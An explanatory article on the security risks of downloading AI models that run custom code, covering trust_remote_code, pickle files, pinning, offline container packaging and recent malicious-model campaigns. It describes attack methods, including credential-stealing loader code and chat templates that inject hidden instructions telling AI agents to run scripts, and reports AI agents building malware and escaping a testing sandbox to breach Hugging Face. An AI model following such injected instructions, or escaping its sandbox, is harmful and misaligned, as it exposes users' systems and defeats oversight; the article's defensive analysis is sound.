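# Third-party AI models that run their own code: supply-chain risks, and how to pin and package them for offline use

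## Why a downloaded model can contain a program

Companies, universities and individuals publish trained AI models for anyone to download. Most use a model hub, a public website where each model has its own repository. A repository is a folder of files with a recorded history. Hugging Face runs the largest hub, with millions of models. To use one, a programmer usually writes a line or two of Python that calls a loading library, most often Hugging Face's Transformers. The library downloads the files and builds the model in memory.

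Most model downloads contain only data, which a library already on the user's machine interprets. Some repositories also contain Python files that the machine must run to load the model. A stranger wrote that code, and it runs with the same access to files and the network as any other program the user starts.

### What is in a model repository

Nearly all the bytes in a downloaded model are weights, the numbers learned in training. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at the common size of two bytes per weight. Publishers tend to split the weights across several files and add a small index of which file holds which part.

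The other files are small. A configuration file, `config.json`, lists settings such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. Tokenizer files hold the rules for cutting text into the numbered pieces that the model processes. A chat model also has a chat template, which turns a list of messages into a single string, with markers between speakers, in the format used in training. Templates are written in Jinja, a small language with loops and conditions, and run on every request. The template also needs a fixed version, which is easy to overlook.

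None of these files contains the model's arithmetic. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that the configuration supplies the settings, while a Python file of "modeling" code defines the layers and their mathematical operations. Together they produce a model with random weights, which the library then replaces with the trained ones. Transformers already includes the modeling code for well-known architectures (an architecture is the skeleton of a model, apart from its weights), but the publisher has to supply the code for a new one.

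### Why publishers ship code

Settings can only adjust features that the library already implements. If researchers invent a new way of encoding word order, no entry in `config.json` can make it work in a library that has no code for it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the main technical reason for including code with a model. Early neural networks used standard layers that a configuration file could describe in full, while current language models often add their own attention mechanisms, preprocessing or hardware-specific optimizations. Without the publisher's code, every user would have to rebuild the architecture by hand.

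Users could also wait for the library to support the model, but that can take a long time. According to Hugging Face's *NomicBERT*, the documentation page for a text-embedding model from the company Nomic, the model came out on 10 February 2024 and was added to Transformers on 1 April 2026, almost 26 months later. Nomic now tells users that its text models need no custom code from Transformers 5.5.0 onwards, though the ready-made snippets at the top of the same page still enable it. This is only one model, and a popular one; others may be added sooner or never. Whether a model needs custom code often depends on the library version as well as the model, so it is worth rechecking after an upgrade.

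In the example in Hugging Face's *Customizing models*, the publisher uploads two Python files next to the weights, one for the configuration class and one for the model. The `auto_map` entry in `config.json` records which class to load and from which file. To load that class, the user has to pass `trust_remote_code=True`.

The file that `auto_map` points to can be in a different repository from the model. The entry then consists of the repository name, two hyphens, and the file and class. Jina AI, another publisher of embedding models, does this for its model `jina-embeddings-v2-base-en`, whose configuration refers to code in `jinaai/jina-bert-implementation`. Publishers presumably do this so that several sets of weights can share one copy of the code and a single fix reaches all of them, but a mistake or malicious change reaches all of them too. Shared code does change, and a sister repository,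 Jina AI's *jina-bert-flash-implementation*, has a history of 109 saved changes from six contributors.

This problem came up in a Hugging Face forum thread about a missing Nomic configuration file. A user whose network blocked Hugging Face had downloaded a Nomic model by hand and pointed the library at the local folder, but loading failed with an error about a file in a second repository. The user had also downloaded that repository, which didn't help. The error message is consistent with the configuration still referring to the second repository by its name on the hub, a simpler explanation than the faulty file conversion another poster guessed at. The user gave up and picked another model.

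### Commits, branches and hashes

Hugging Face repositories are built on Git, the version-control system that most programmers use. Git saves each change as a commit and gives it a hash, a 40-character string computed from the files and the history before them. Changing even one character in a file produces a different hash, so a commit hash always identifies the same exact state of a repository.

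A branch is a name for the latest commit in a line of work. The main branch is usually called "main", and it moves each time the publisher saves a change to it. A tag is meant to stay in place, though publishers can move it too. Hugging Face's *Sharing* explains that a user can request a model by commit hash, tag or branch, using the `revision` parameter. Hugging Face documents the default as "main", so a program that omits the parameter loads the publisher's latest version, which can change from one day to the next. Even official examples use names that can move. The NomicBERT page loads its model from `refs/pr/57`, which refers to a proposed change that its proposer can still update.

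Weights are too big for Git to handle well, so the hub stores them elsewhere and leaves a small pointer file in the repository. According to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*, the pointer includes the size of the weights file and its SHA-256, a hash of its contents. The commit hash fixes the pointer, and the pointer fixes the weights, so a single commit hash covers every byte of a 14-gigabyte model. It does not cover files in any other repository, including one that `auto_map` refers to.

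### Pickle and safetensors

Like Python files, weight files in the older format can run code when they are loaded. PyTorch, the framework underneath most published models, traditionally saved weights with pickle, Python's general-purpose tool for writing objects to disk. Python's documentation warns that reading a malicious pickle file can execute arbitrary code.

A model saved as a pickle file can contain a program because the file is a list of instructions for a small virtual machine, which carries them out when the file is loaded. Most of the instructions rebuild harmless things such as lists and arrays of numbers. But one kind imports any Python function by name, and another calls the function with arguments taken from the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the basic attack, which uses little more than these two instructions to import `posix.system`, a function that runs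 operating system commands, and call it with a command the attacker chose. The command runs during loading, before anyone uses the model.

Hugging Face created safetensors so that a model file could not contain a program. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a file consists of a header of at most 100 megabytes that describes the arrays, followed by the raw numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling anything. Safetensors is now the default format on the Hugging Face Hub, and the Transformers library uses it whenever a repository offers it.

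Pickle files are still in use. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found them in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found them in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories, or 9.3%. *PickleBall* counted repositories of any age, while Qin and colleagues counted only those created between July 2025 and June 2026, which excludes older models that still carry their old files. The two figures therefore don't show that pickle use collapsed within a year or so.

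People who must load pickle files can use PyTorch's restricted mode, which permits only a short list of approved functions. This helps, but the mode also blocks some popular models, and some libraries respond by turning it off. Among 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, Kellas and colleagues found 219 (15.4%) with at least one model that the mode would block. The mode has also had a serious flaw. In PyTorch versions before 2.10.0, a crafted file could corrupt memory and potentially run code even with the restriction on, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of known vulnerabilities. There is little reason to use a pickle file when the publisher also offers safetensors.

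Safetensors does not protect against custom code. The Python files are stored beside the weights, and the library runs them separately. A repository can keep every weight in safetensors and still ship a modeling file that copies the user's passwords. Common security scanners do not help much either. Siddiq and colleagues ran four of them, including PickleScan and ModelScan, on repositories with custom code. The scanners reported nothing in the code that can run at load time because they mainly inspect weight files, so the lack of warnings is not evidence that the code was safe.

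### How many models carry custom code

Siddiq and colleagues also made the broadest count so far of model repositories with custom code, covering five hubs. In January 2026, 36,697 of the 2,107,935 model repositories on Hugging Face had custom code.

| Hub | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
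| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

The researchers counted a repository if it had the hub's `custom_code` tag, contained a file named `tokenizer.py`, `__init__.py` or `hubconf.py`, or contained a Python file whose name begins with `modeling_`, `tokenization_` or `configuration_`. They included everything on OpenMMLab because it has its own loading library.

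These conditions can both overcount and undercount models that need custom code to load. They detect files that look like loading code, but the model may not need those files. When the researchers traced which Python files could run during loading, they found that about half could (67,009 of 128,487). A repository that holds only weights and borrows its code from elsewhere has no such files, so it is counted only if it has the tag. Adding the rows together would probably count some models twice, because a mirroring feature that OpenCSG introduced in 2024 copied in thousands of repositories from other sites.

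The larger problem is that 1.74% is a share of repositories, not the chance that a given user will meet custom code. The table counts every repository equally, but most of the two million repositories on Hugging Face are hardly used, and a few are used heavily. Nomic's `nomic-embed-text-v1.5`, which had 16,424,009 downloads in a single month in the summer of 2026, would count the same as a student's abandoned experiment. Downloads are a poor measure of users as well, since automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, but they are enough to show how uneven use is. A user's chance of meeting custom code depends on what they are looking for. On Hugging Face, 64.4% of the repositories with custom code are for text generation, and the researchers use DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models of 2025, as their example of a model loaded with `trust_remote_code`. Somebody who wants a recent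 language model with an unusual architecture should expect to have to decide whether to run custom code.

### A model in two repositories, and a cluster with no way out

Suppose an engineer wants to offer a 7-billion-parameter chat model to colleagues who will type confidential material into it. Repository A holds the weights in safetensors format, along with the configuration, tokenizer files and chat template. The `auto_map` entry in A's configuration refers to repository B, which holds the Python code. Different people may control the two repositories, and the "main" branch of each can change at any time. The model will run on a cluster (a pool of servers managed as one) with no outbound network access. An inference server such as vLLM will load the model and answer requests.

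By default, the inference server would try to fetch A and B from the hub when it starts, which would fail on this cluster. Everything therefore has to be packaged beforehand, normally in a container image. This is a packaged file system containing the operating-system libraries, Python, the inference server and whatever else the service needs. The cluster starts identical running copies from the image, called containers. Putting the model's files into the image at build time is called baking.

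A build tool makes an image by following a list of instructions. Each instruction that changes files adds a layer, which is an archive of what it added, altered or removed. The finished file system combines these layers, with later ones overriding earlier ones. Deleting a file in a later layer only hides it, so anyone who unpacks the image can still find a password that was copied in at step three and deleted at step four. When an instruction changes, the tool rebuilds that instruction's layer and every layer after it, and reuses the earlier ones. A small security fix therefore forces a rebuild of the 14-gigabyte layer of weights if the fix comes before the weights in the list, but not if it comes after.

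Each layer has a SHA-256 hash. A short document called the manifest lists those hashes, and the hash of the manifest is the image digest. The digest identifies an exact version of an image, as a commit hash does for a repository. Images also have tags, such as "latest", but these can be moved to a different version, like branches. If the model's files are built into the image, the digest covers A's weights, B's code and every installed package, which no single commit hash can do.

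You can't tell from a digest how the contents will behave when they run. B's code is ordinary Python and can try to open a network connection at any time. Traffic that leaves a machine or a cluster is called egress. It includes file uploads, but also requests to look up a web address, since a program can hide data in the address itself. Loading libraries have an offline mode, but B's code can ignore that setting because it applies only to the library. Guaranteeing no egress therefore requires blocking it in the network around the container.

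At the end, the engineer should be able to give a sceptical colleague from the security team evidence about any running copy of the model. This includes the commit hashes of A and B, all package versions, and the name of the person who read and accepted B's code at that commit. The digest of the running image should match the digest from the build. The engineer should also have a record of a test in which a connection from a container on the cluster to the outside failed. When someone later finds a flaw in one of the packages, the engineer should be able to replace that package and show that the weights and the model's code are still, byte for byte, the ones that passed review.

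## What happens when a model's custom code is loaded

The shortest way to load the example model is `AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("A", trust_remote_code=True)`. `AutoModelForCausalLM` is one of Transformers' auto classes, which read a model's configuration and pick the matching class, so the user doesn't have to know its name. Two of the library's source files handle most of what happens next. Hugging Face's *auto factory* (2021) selects the class, and its *dynamic module utils* (2021) fetches Python files from a repository and runs them. Both files have a 2021 copyright notice, but Hugging Face keeps revising them, so the steps below follow the source as of mid-2026.

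### Reading the configuration

The library starts by downloading `config.json` from A and recording which commit it came from. It then builds a configuration object from the file and looks for an `auto_map` entry. MiniMax-M2.7, a language model from the Chinese company MiniMax, had a short one in mid-2026:

```json
"auto_map": {
    "AutoConfig": "configuration_minimax_m2.MiniMaxM2Config",
    "AutoModelForCausalLM": "modeling_minimax_m2.MiniMaxM2ForCausalLM"
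}
```

Each line has an auto class on the left and, on the right, a file name without `.py`, a full stop and the name of a class in that file. A user who calls `AutoModelForCausalLM` gets `MiniMaxM2ForCausalLM` if the permission check allows it.

The `AutoConfig` line points to a Python class, though it is easy to overlook because a configuration sounds like data. The library needs this class before it can choose a model class, so if the user has allowed custom code, the publisher's configuration file runs first, before the library opens any weights. Without an `AutoConfig` line, the model file runs first.

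### The permission check

The official reference, Hugging Face's *Auto Classes*, gives the default for `trust_remote_code` as `False`. In the source, leaving the setting out is not quite the same as setting it to `False`. The outcome also depends on whether Transformers has its own class for the architecture. For a model with a matching `auto_map` line, the possibilities are:

| `trust_remote_code` | Transformers has a built-in class | Transformers has no built-in class |
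|---|---|---|
| `True` | Runs the publisher's code | Runs the publisher's code |
| `False` | Uses the built-in class | Stops with an error |
| Left out | Uses the built-in class | Shows a yes/no question for 15 seconds, then stops with an error |

A model folder on the user's own disk goes through the same check. A server process normally has nobody to answer the yes/no question, so loading fails, which is the safer result.

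With `trust_remote_code=True`, Transformers uses the publisher's code even when it has a built-in class for the architecture. Many people probably read the setting as permission to use that code only if there is no alternative. The only exception in the library's source is for users who have registered their own class for the architecture, in which case the library uses that class. For MiniMax-M2.7, a Hugging Face employee proposed deleting the `auto_map` entry because Transformers now included the architecture, but the Transformers snippets on the same page still set `trust_remote_code=True`. While the entry remained, anyone who pasted one of those snippets ran the repository's files unnecessarily.

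For the example model, the question would include links to both repositories and a note that A references custom code in B. Only the link to B is useful, because A has no Python files to inspect. Neither link includes a commit hash, so a user could read one version of B and run another if its publisher made a change in between. The value `True` specifies neither a repository nor a version, so if A's publisher later edits the configuration to refer to a third repository, the same line of Python will run the code in that one.

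### From download to first run

The library finds the code by looking for two hyphens in the `auto_map` value. If a repository name comes before them, it downloads the file from that repository. Otherwise, it uses the model's own repository. The version it downloads depends on the `revision` and `code_revision` settings, which the section on pinning covers.

The library then scans the file for the outside packages it needs and tries to import each one. If any are missing, loading stops with an error that includes a `pip install` command for them. The package names in that command come directly from the publisher's file, so they are worth checking before you run it.

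Next, the library copies the file and any neighbouring files it imports to the module cache, a folder separate from the ordinary download cache. Each commit of a hub repository gets its own subfolder. For example, after a Nomic embedding model failed to load, a user called lbwavebo-uber posted an error message on Hugging Face with a path that begins with `transformers_modules.nomic-ai.nomic-bert-2048`, followed by a 40-character commit hash and the name of the Python file. Newer versions of the library replace each hyphen in these names with `_hyphen_`, which matters when searching a disk for them.

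The commit hash in the path doesn't guarantee that the cached code matches that commit. For a hub model, the library checks that the file exists in the module cache but doesn't compare it with the download. Anyone who can write to that folder can change the code that runs, and the path will still show the reviewed commit. Siddiq and colleagues include replacing cached files in their threat scenarios. For a model loaded from a local folder, the library compares the cached file with the source file and names the subfolder after a hash of the source files.

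If the library downloads new code files and the user hasn't requested a particular version, it logs a warning to check the files for malicious additions. It then imports them immediately, so the user has no time to act on the warning.

The publisher's code first runs when the function `get_class_in_module` calls Python's `exec_module`. To import a file, Python runs it from top to bottom. Most of a typical modeling file consists of class definitions, which do little at this stage, but any other top-level statement also takes effect, including one that opens a network connection. *Free Hugs*, by the security company Checkmarx, demonstrates this with a configuration that refers to a nonexistent class. Python runs the whole file, including an operating-system command, before the library looks for the class and fails to find it. Loading can therefore fail with an error after the code has already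 run.

Just before the import, the library computes a SHA-256 hash of the code files. It compares this hash only with the one from an earlier import in the same process, to determine whether to run the file again. It has no list of approved hashes, so the comparison is not a security check.

Once the library has the class, it runs the publisher's code to set up the model's layers. The library normally fills these layers with the weights itself, but the publisher's class can replace the method that reads the weights. Every request then goes through the class's `forward` method, which does the model's arithmetic. The publisher's code therefore keeps running as long as the service does, and a test that only loads the model can miss code that activates only on a certain date or in response to a certain prompt.

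Custom code can also affect other models in the same process, because the library registers the new class for later use. *Avoid overwrite existing local implementation when loading remote custom model* (Isotr0py, 2025) describes a case involving an embedding model from Alibaba. After someone loaded it with `trust_remote_code=True`, its custom class replaced the built-in class for Qwen2, a widely used family of language models. Ordinary Qwen2 models loaded later in that process used the custom class, even with `trust_remote_code=False`. Hugging Face merged a fix in June 2025, but the mid-2026 source still registers custom classes with overwriting allowed, so it seems prudent to run a model with custom code in its own process.

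### What the code can reach

`exec_module` runs the file inside the process that called it, without a sandbox. The publisher's code can read the environment variables, where many services keep passwords and access keys. It can also open network connections and read every file that the user account can read, including files in folders mounted into a container.

The custom code may also be able to read the user's Hugging Face token, which `hf auth login` saves to disk and which gives access to the user's private models. Legitimate code uses this token too. In *Model failing in prod after today's config.yaml update*, philipkiely-baseten reported that a Nomic embedding model had suddenly stopped loading in production. Loading failed with an error that a token was required, which seemed to come from line 65 of a Python file in a separate repository, `nomic-bert-2048`. Passing a token to the loading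 function had no effect. The model loaded again after the user logged in to Hugging Face on the machine, which made the token available to any code in the process. Nomic's developers were only trying to support private models as well as public ones, but malicious code could have read the token in the same way.

The engineer worries most about the confidential text that colleagues will type. The publisher's `forward` method receives each prompt as a list of token numbers, which anyone with the tokenizer can turn back into text. The code could save the prompts or send them elsewhere. It runs in the same process as the loading library and could also change that library's functions in memory, so offline mode doesn't protect against it.

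Running the model in a container limits the files its code can read to those in the image and any that are mounted. The code can still read the environment variables and the prompts. The example service needs no Hugging Face token once A and B are in the image, so the engineer should leave the token out.

### Code in a second repository

The embedding model `jina-embeddings-v3` has the same arrangement as the example model. Its weights are in Jina AI's repository of that name, and one line of its `auto_map` reads:

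```json
"AutoModel": "jinaai/xlm-roberta-flash-implementation--modeling_lora.XLMRobertaLoRA"
```

The other lines also refer to `xlm-roberta-flash-implementation`, as can be seen in an edit proposed by sigridjineth, in *Update config.json*.

A repository name in `auto_map` overrides the location the model is loaded from. If the engineer downloads all of A and loads it from a local folder, the library still looks up B by name on the hub, which is probably why the forum user's two hand-copied folders didn't work. In the thread about the missing token, another user worked around the problem by copying the Python files into the model's folder and deleting the repository name from each `auto_map` line.

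A change to the repository that holds a model's code can break the model, even if the model's own repository hasn't changed. The user lbwavebo-uber posted an error from loading `nomic-embed-text-v1`, but the fault was in `nomic-bert-2048`. A second user had the same problem with an application that had worked that afternoon. Nomic soon fixed the fault.

Omitting `trust_remote_code` can also cause Transformers to load the wrong class. The configuration of `jina-embeddings-v3` gives its type as `xlm-roberta`, an architecture built into Transformers. According to the table above, a user who omits the setting should get the built-in class without a prompt or an error. But Jina AI's version has different layers, so its weights won't fit properly and the model's output is likely to be useless. Hugging Face now documents a built-in version that needs no custom code, in a separate repository called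 `jina-embeddings-v3-hf`. People who use the original name don't get this version automatically.

### Fine-tuned copies that still use the original code

Many models on the hub are fine-tuned copies, which someone has trained further on their own data. Publishers usually save these copies with `save_pretrained`, which writes a folder that they then upload. If the model uses custom code, the library can copy the Python files into the folder and change `auto_map` to refer to them, but it changes only the line for the auto class under which it registered the object.

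A copy can therefore end up half converted. In one model, apparently a fine-tuned version of `jina-embeddings-v3`, the `AutoConfig` line refers to a file in the model's own repository, but the `AutoModel` line still refers to `xlm-roberta-flash-implementation`. Anyone who loads this copy and allows custom code to run gets weights from the new publisher and model code from Jina AI.

Some versions of Transformers could also add a reference. A 2025 version of Hugging Face's *configuration utils* imported a function called `add_model_info_to_auto_map`, which, judging by its name, wrote the model's repository into the entries. Publishers may also write the name in themselves. Hugging Face's guide to custom models tells publishers who support several tasks to edit `auto_map` by hand, and its template puts the publisher's repository name before every class. If somebody else copies all the files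 to a new repository, the entries still name the original one.

The original author can then change or delete code that other people's models depend on, perhaps without knowing that those models exist. A reviewer may also read the wrong code, because the copy can contain Python files that look like the model's code but never run when `auto_map` refers to a different repository. Following each `auto_map` entry to its file is safer than reading whatever Python is in the repository.

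### Tokenizers, processors, generation code and adapters

Like `config.json`, a tokenizer's configuration file, `tokenizer_config.json`, can have an `auto_map` that leads to custom code. An entry can list two classes, one for a slower version of the tokenizer and one for a faster version. Programs often load the tokenizer before the model, so its code may run first. Checkmarx showed a valid model paired with a malicious tokenizer, which someone who checked only the model's code would miss. Processors, which prepare images or sound for a model, can also load custom classes through `auto_map`. A search for `auto_map` should therefore cover every JSON file in the repository.

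A repository can replace the library's usual procedure for producing text by including a file called `custom_generate/generate.py`, which needs no `auto_map` entry. If the model's own repository has this file and the user has allowed custom code, `from_pretrained` imports it and replaces the model's `generate` method. A program can also load generation code from a different repository or a local folder when it calls `generate`, which can be long after the model has loaded. This also requires `trust_remote_code`. Hugging Face's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`* extended that requirement to local folders in June 2026.

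An adapter can make Transformers load a model from a different repository. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies a larger base model, and its configuration file contains the base model's name. If PEFT, Hugging Face's library for adapters, is installed, Transformers looks for this file. When it finds one in a hub repository, it loads the base model listed there, including any custom code. The user may have typed only the adapter's name and never looked at the base model's repository.

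### Inference servers and other tools

The example service will use an inference server, so the engineer won't call `from_pretrained` directly. With vLLM, the equivalent is to add `--trust-remote-code` to the start-up command, which covers the configuration, tokenizer and model. vLLM passes this setting, along with the requested versions of the model and the code, to a thin wrapper around the Transformers function that fetches and imports custom classes. According to vLLM's documentation, the wrapper ignores any errors. If B's file runs and then fails, the server may try another way to load the model, so a successful start doesn't show that B's code never ran.

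vLLM has its own implementations of many architectures and often doesn't need the publisher's modeling code at all. The MiniMax-M2.7 page gives a vLLM command without the trust option, right beside Transformers snippets that turn it on. It makes sense to try the server without the option first and add it only if the model won't load, after someone has read the code. Instructions written for Transformers don't settle whether vLLM needs it.

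Other tools may choose the custom-code setting for the user. NVIDIA's *bridge.models.hf_pretrained.utils* documents a function that decides whether to enable custom code for a Hugging Face repository. The user's explicit `True` or `False` takes priority, but the function also has a built-in list of safe names, including `deepseek-ai`, `google`, `mistralai` and NVIDIA itself. Most of these names cover whole organisations rather than individual models or versions. An explicit `False` is therefore safer than omitting the setting when another tool calls Transformers for the user.

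PyTorch Hub, a smaller and older collection of models, has a similar setting called `trust_repo`. Its models are in GitHub repositories, and each has a Python file, `hubconf.py`, that defines how to load them. There is no data-only alternative, so every load runs the publisher's code. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.hub* shows that in version 2.2, `trust_repo=False` makes the library ask the user for permission, whereas `trust_remote_code=False` in Transformers blocks the code. If the user leaves `trust_repo` out, PyTorch Hub gives a warning and then runs the code. PyTorch can also save a user's approval of a repository, but it records only the owner and the name, so the approval also covers any code the owner publishes there later.

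## How attackers have used model repositories

An attacker can run code on other people's machines by publishing a repository on a model hub and waiting for somebody to load it with custom code allowed. Anyone can open an account, and the attack doesn't require a flaw in the loading library. The known cases differ mainly in why the victim trusted the repository. Some people took a model from a stranger, and others mistook an imitation for the original. A trusted publisher's account or name can also pass to somebody else, and an update can make a previously safe model dangerous.

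### Models from strangers

On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, apparently a fine-tuned copy of a small language model from Meta. Its `auto_map` pointed to Python files that stole credentials from anyone who loaded the model with `trust_remote_code=True`. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes the findings of JFrog, the security company that discovered the model.

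The code collected environment variables and the token that gives a container access to Kubernetes, the software that manages many clusters. It then uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, using an access token that the attacker had put in the code. Many companies let their servers reach Hugging Face to download models, and a firewall that checks only the destination would have let this upload through too. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, April 2026) describes a malicious JavaScript package that also stored stolen data on Hugging Face. The example cluster therefore has to block Hugging Face along with everything else.

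JFrog concluded that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built and uploaded the model. Nobody has identified the person directing it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine, and the model's code posted the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face. Five hours later the same account, now renamed, published `mistral-7b-utterance`, which contained no weights. The hub showed no warning about it.

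Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories that day. Only two were malicious models. Judging by their names, nine of the others were tests and two were meant to hold stolen data. JFrog knows of no outside victim.

The first model also carried its malicious code in two pickle files, and its chat template was written to break out of Jinja. PyTorch's restricted mode, the default since version 2.6, blocks those pickle files. Transformers renders templates in a sandbox that stops the template attack, but some inference servers use ordinary Jinja, which lacks that protection.

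Malicious pickle files are an older problem on Hugging Face. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that the security company ReversingLabs found models there that opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets an attacker run commands on it. The security company Rapid7 found attackers using pickle-based model files on Hugging Face to install remote access trojans, which let an attacker control a computer.

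A third-party model can also cause harm without running code when it loads. On 26 November 2026, the Malspark project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) explains how they worked. All five used GGUF, a format popular with people who run models on their own computers. A GGUF file holds the weights, the settings and usually the chat template.

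Three of the models came from an account called timdedid and targeted AI agents that can run commands. If the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction, invisible to the user, to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Malspark couldn't recover the script, so nobody has established what it did.

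Chat templates work much the same way for safetensors models, so the template in repository A also needs a review. It is usually short enough to read in full. The example service only answers messages and can't run commands, which makes this attack much less useful against it, but a malicious template could still change the answers people receive.

### Imitations of well-known models

An attacker can attract more users by copying a trusted name. In October 2026, Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts, with most of the repositories disguised as small test versions of Qwen2. The attacker targeted servers with graphics cards whose owners run models through the serving tools Xinference and GPUStack. The malicious code ran only if the user had allowed custom code. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*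 (Antipov, 2026) summarises the report in Russian.

The most popular imitation, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no real model. It installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever someone stopped it. Some versions also opened a reverse shell, so the attacker might still have had access after someone deleted the miner. Hugging Face's automated checks missed the malicious code.

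Pluto found the first wave through backup files that the attacker had accidentally left in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the linked accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. The attacker later published a version that could escape from a container and take over the server running it. A container alone therefore does not make unknown code safe, especially on a server that also runs other people's work.

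A simpler fake Qwen2 model had appeared in March. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), the repository `LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model` had only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file where the weights should have been. The file opened a reverse shell to a rented server in Singapore. Anyone who checked the file size could have seen the problem, since even a model with half a billion weights takes up about a gigabyte. This check takes a few seconds and would also have exposed `mistral-7b-utterance`, but not the GGUF models, which contained real weights and produced normal answers.

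HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a May 2026 attack in which an account called Open-OSS copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter, including nearly all of its description and a link to OpenAI's documentation. The copied description differed only in telling users to download the repository and run a script. The script printed fake training output to look like an ordinary loader while it fetched and ran a hidden command. On Windows, the command led to a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other files. On Linux and macOS, it failed without an error message.

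The `trust_remote_code` setting made no difference here because the victim ran the script by hand. This theft would not have affected the example service, which runs on Linux, but it might have affected the engineer's laptop. Someone has to download and inspect A and B before they reach the cluster, and a machine with many saved passwords is a poor place to do that.

The fake repository topped Hugging Face's list of trending models before the hub removed it. HiddenLayer found that 657 of its 667 likes came from accounts whose names followed two machine-generated patterns. HiddenLayer also found six repositories from another account with nearly the same script, several of which used the names of well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Following a link from the publisher's own website and comparing the account name character by character is safer than relying on likes or trending rank.

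### Accounts and names that change hands

Checking a model's name carefully does not help if someone else has acquired that name. A hub repository's name consists of the account name and the model name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), an investigation for Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. The new owner could then upload a different model under the old name, and any program that requested the model by name alone would download it.

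If a publisher deletes its account, programs that use its models start to fail, and their owners have a chance to notice. The deletion is harder to spot if the models were first moved to a new account, for example after an acquisition, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old names to the new ones. Programs keep working, so their owners have no reason to update the code. But if an attacker registers the old account name and recreates a model there, the redirect stops and requests for that model go to the attacker's version, and users may see no interruption.

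Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. They looked for models that the services still offered even though the original account no longer existed. For each service, they registered one abandoned name, uploaded a model containing a reverse shell and deployed it. Both attempts gave them access to the environment running the model. On Vertex AI, this was a dedicated container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud, while on Azure they gained whatever permissions the deployment had. They then removed the malicious code.

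Google started daily scans for models with missing publishers after the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, and it blocks the deployment of any it finds. But a provider's scan can't fix every program that refers to a model directly. Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of GitHub projects, including several well-known ones, that used names an attacker could register. Some of the names were in default settings or example notebooks, where a developer might not think to look. These experiments showed that the attack works, but not that criminals had used it.

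The example model depends on two publishers' account names. If B's publisher deleted its account, a new owner of that name could supply the code for A, and A's publisher might not notice. Requesting B by commit hash should make this attack fail with an error. Keeping a reviewed copy removes the dependence on the name.

An attacker can also steal the password or access token of a publisher who is still active. Siddiq and colleagues include this in their threat scenarios. It would defeat most of the checks people use to judge a repository, because the account would have the right name, a long history and plenty of genuine downloads. None of the malicious-model campaigns described here involved such a takeover, perhaps because attackers find it easier to open new accounts than to break into established ones.

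A break-in at the hub itself could put many publishers' repositories at risk at once. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems and stole credentials, but the company saw no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*. SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* identified the agents as OpenAI's.

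### Updates that turn a model malicious

The other two GGUF models that Malspark found became more dangerous after people had started downloading them. An account called Mir2k uploaded them on 22 and 24 November 2026 with a Windows trojan attached to the end of each file. Programs that run GGUF models ignore anything after the weights, so the models worked normally and the trojan did nothing. The chat templates were harmless at first.

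On 26 November, Mir2k replaced both templates. The new ones made the model begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command line. If a user copied and ran the command, it would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. The trojan could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and webcam video, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that people who downloaded the files before 26 November still have the trojan, but not the template that triggers it. Someone who had reviewed the earlier, harmless template and kept following the main branch would have received the new one without a second review. Pinning the older version would have prevented this, but it would also have preserved the file containing the trojan.

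Safetensors would have prevented half of this attack, the trojan appended to the weights, because its loader refuses files with extra data after them. It does not protect the template, which a publisher can change in a small update without touching the weights. An engineer who compares only the hashes of the large files would miss that change.

Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories, some named after models that did not exist yet, such as `Qwen4-27B`. The owner presumably hoped to attract people searching for these models on release day. A repository's age is a weak sign of safety if its owner can create it empty and add files later.

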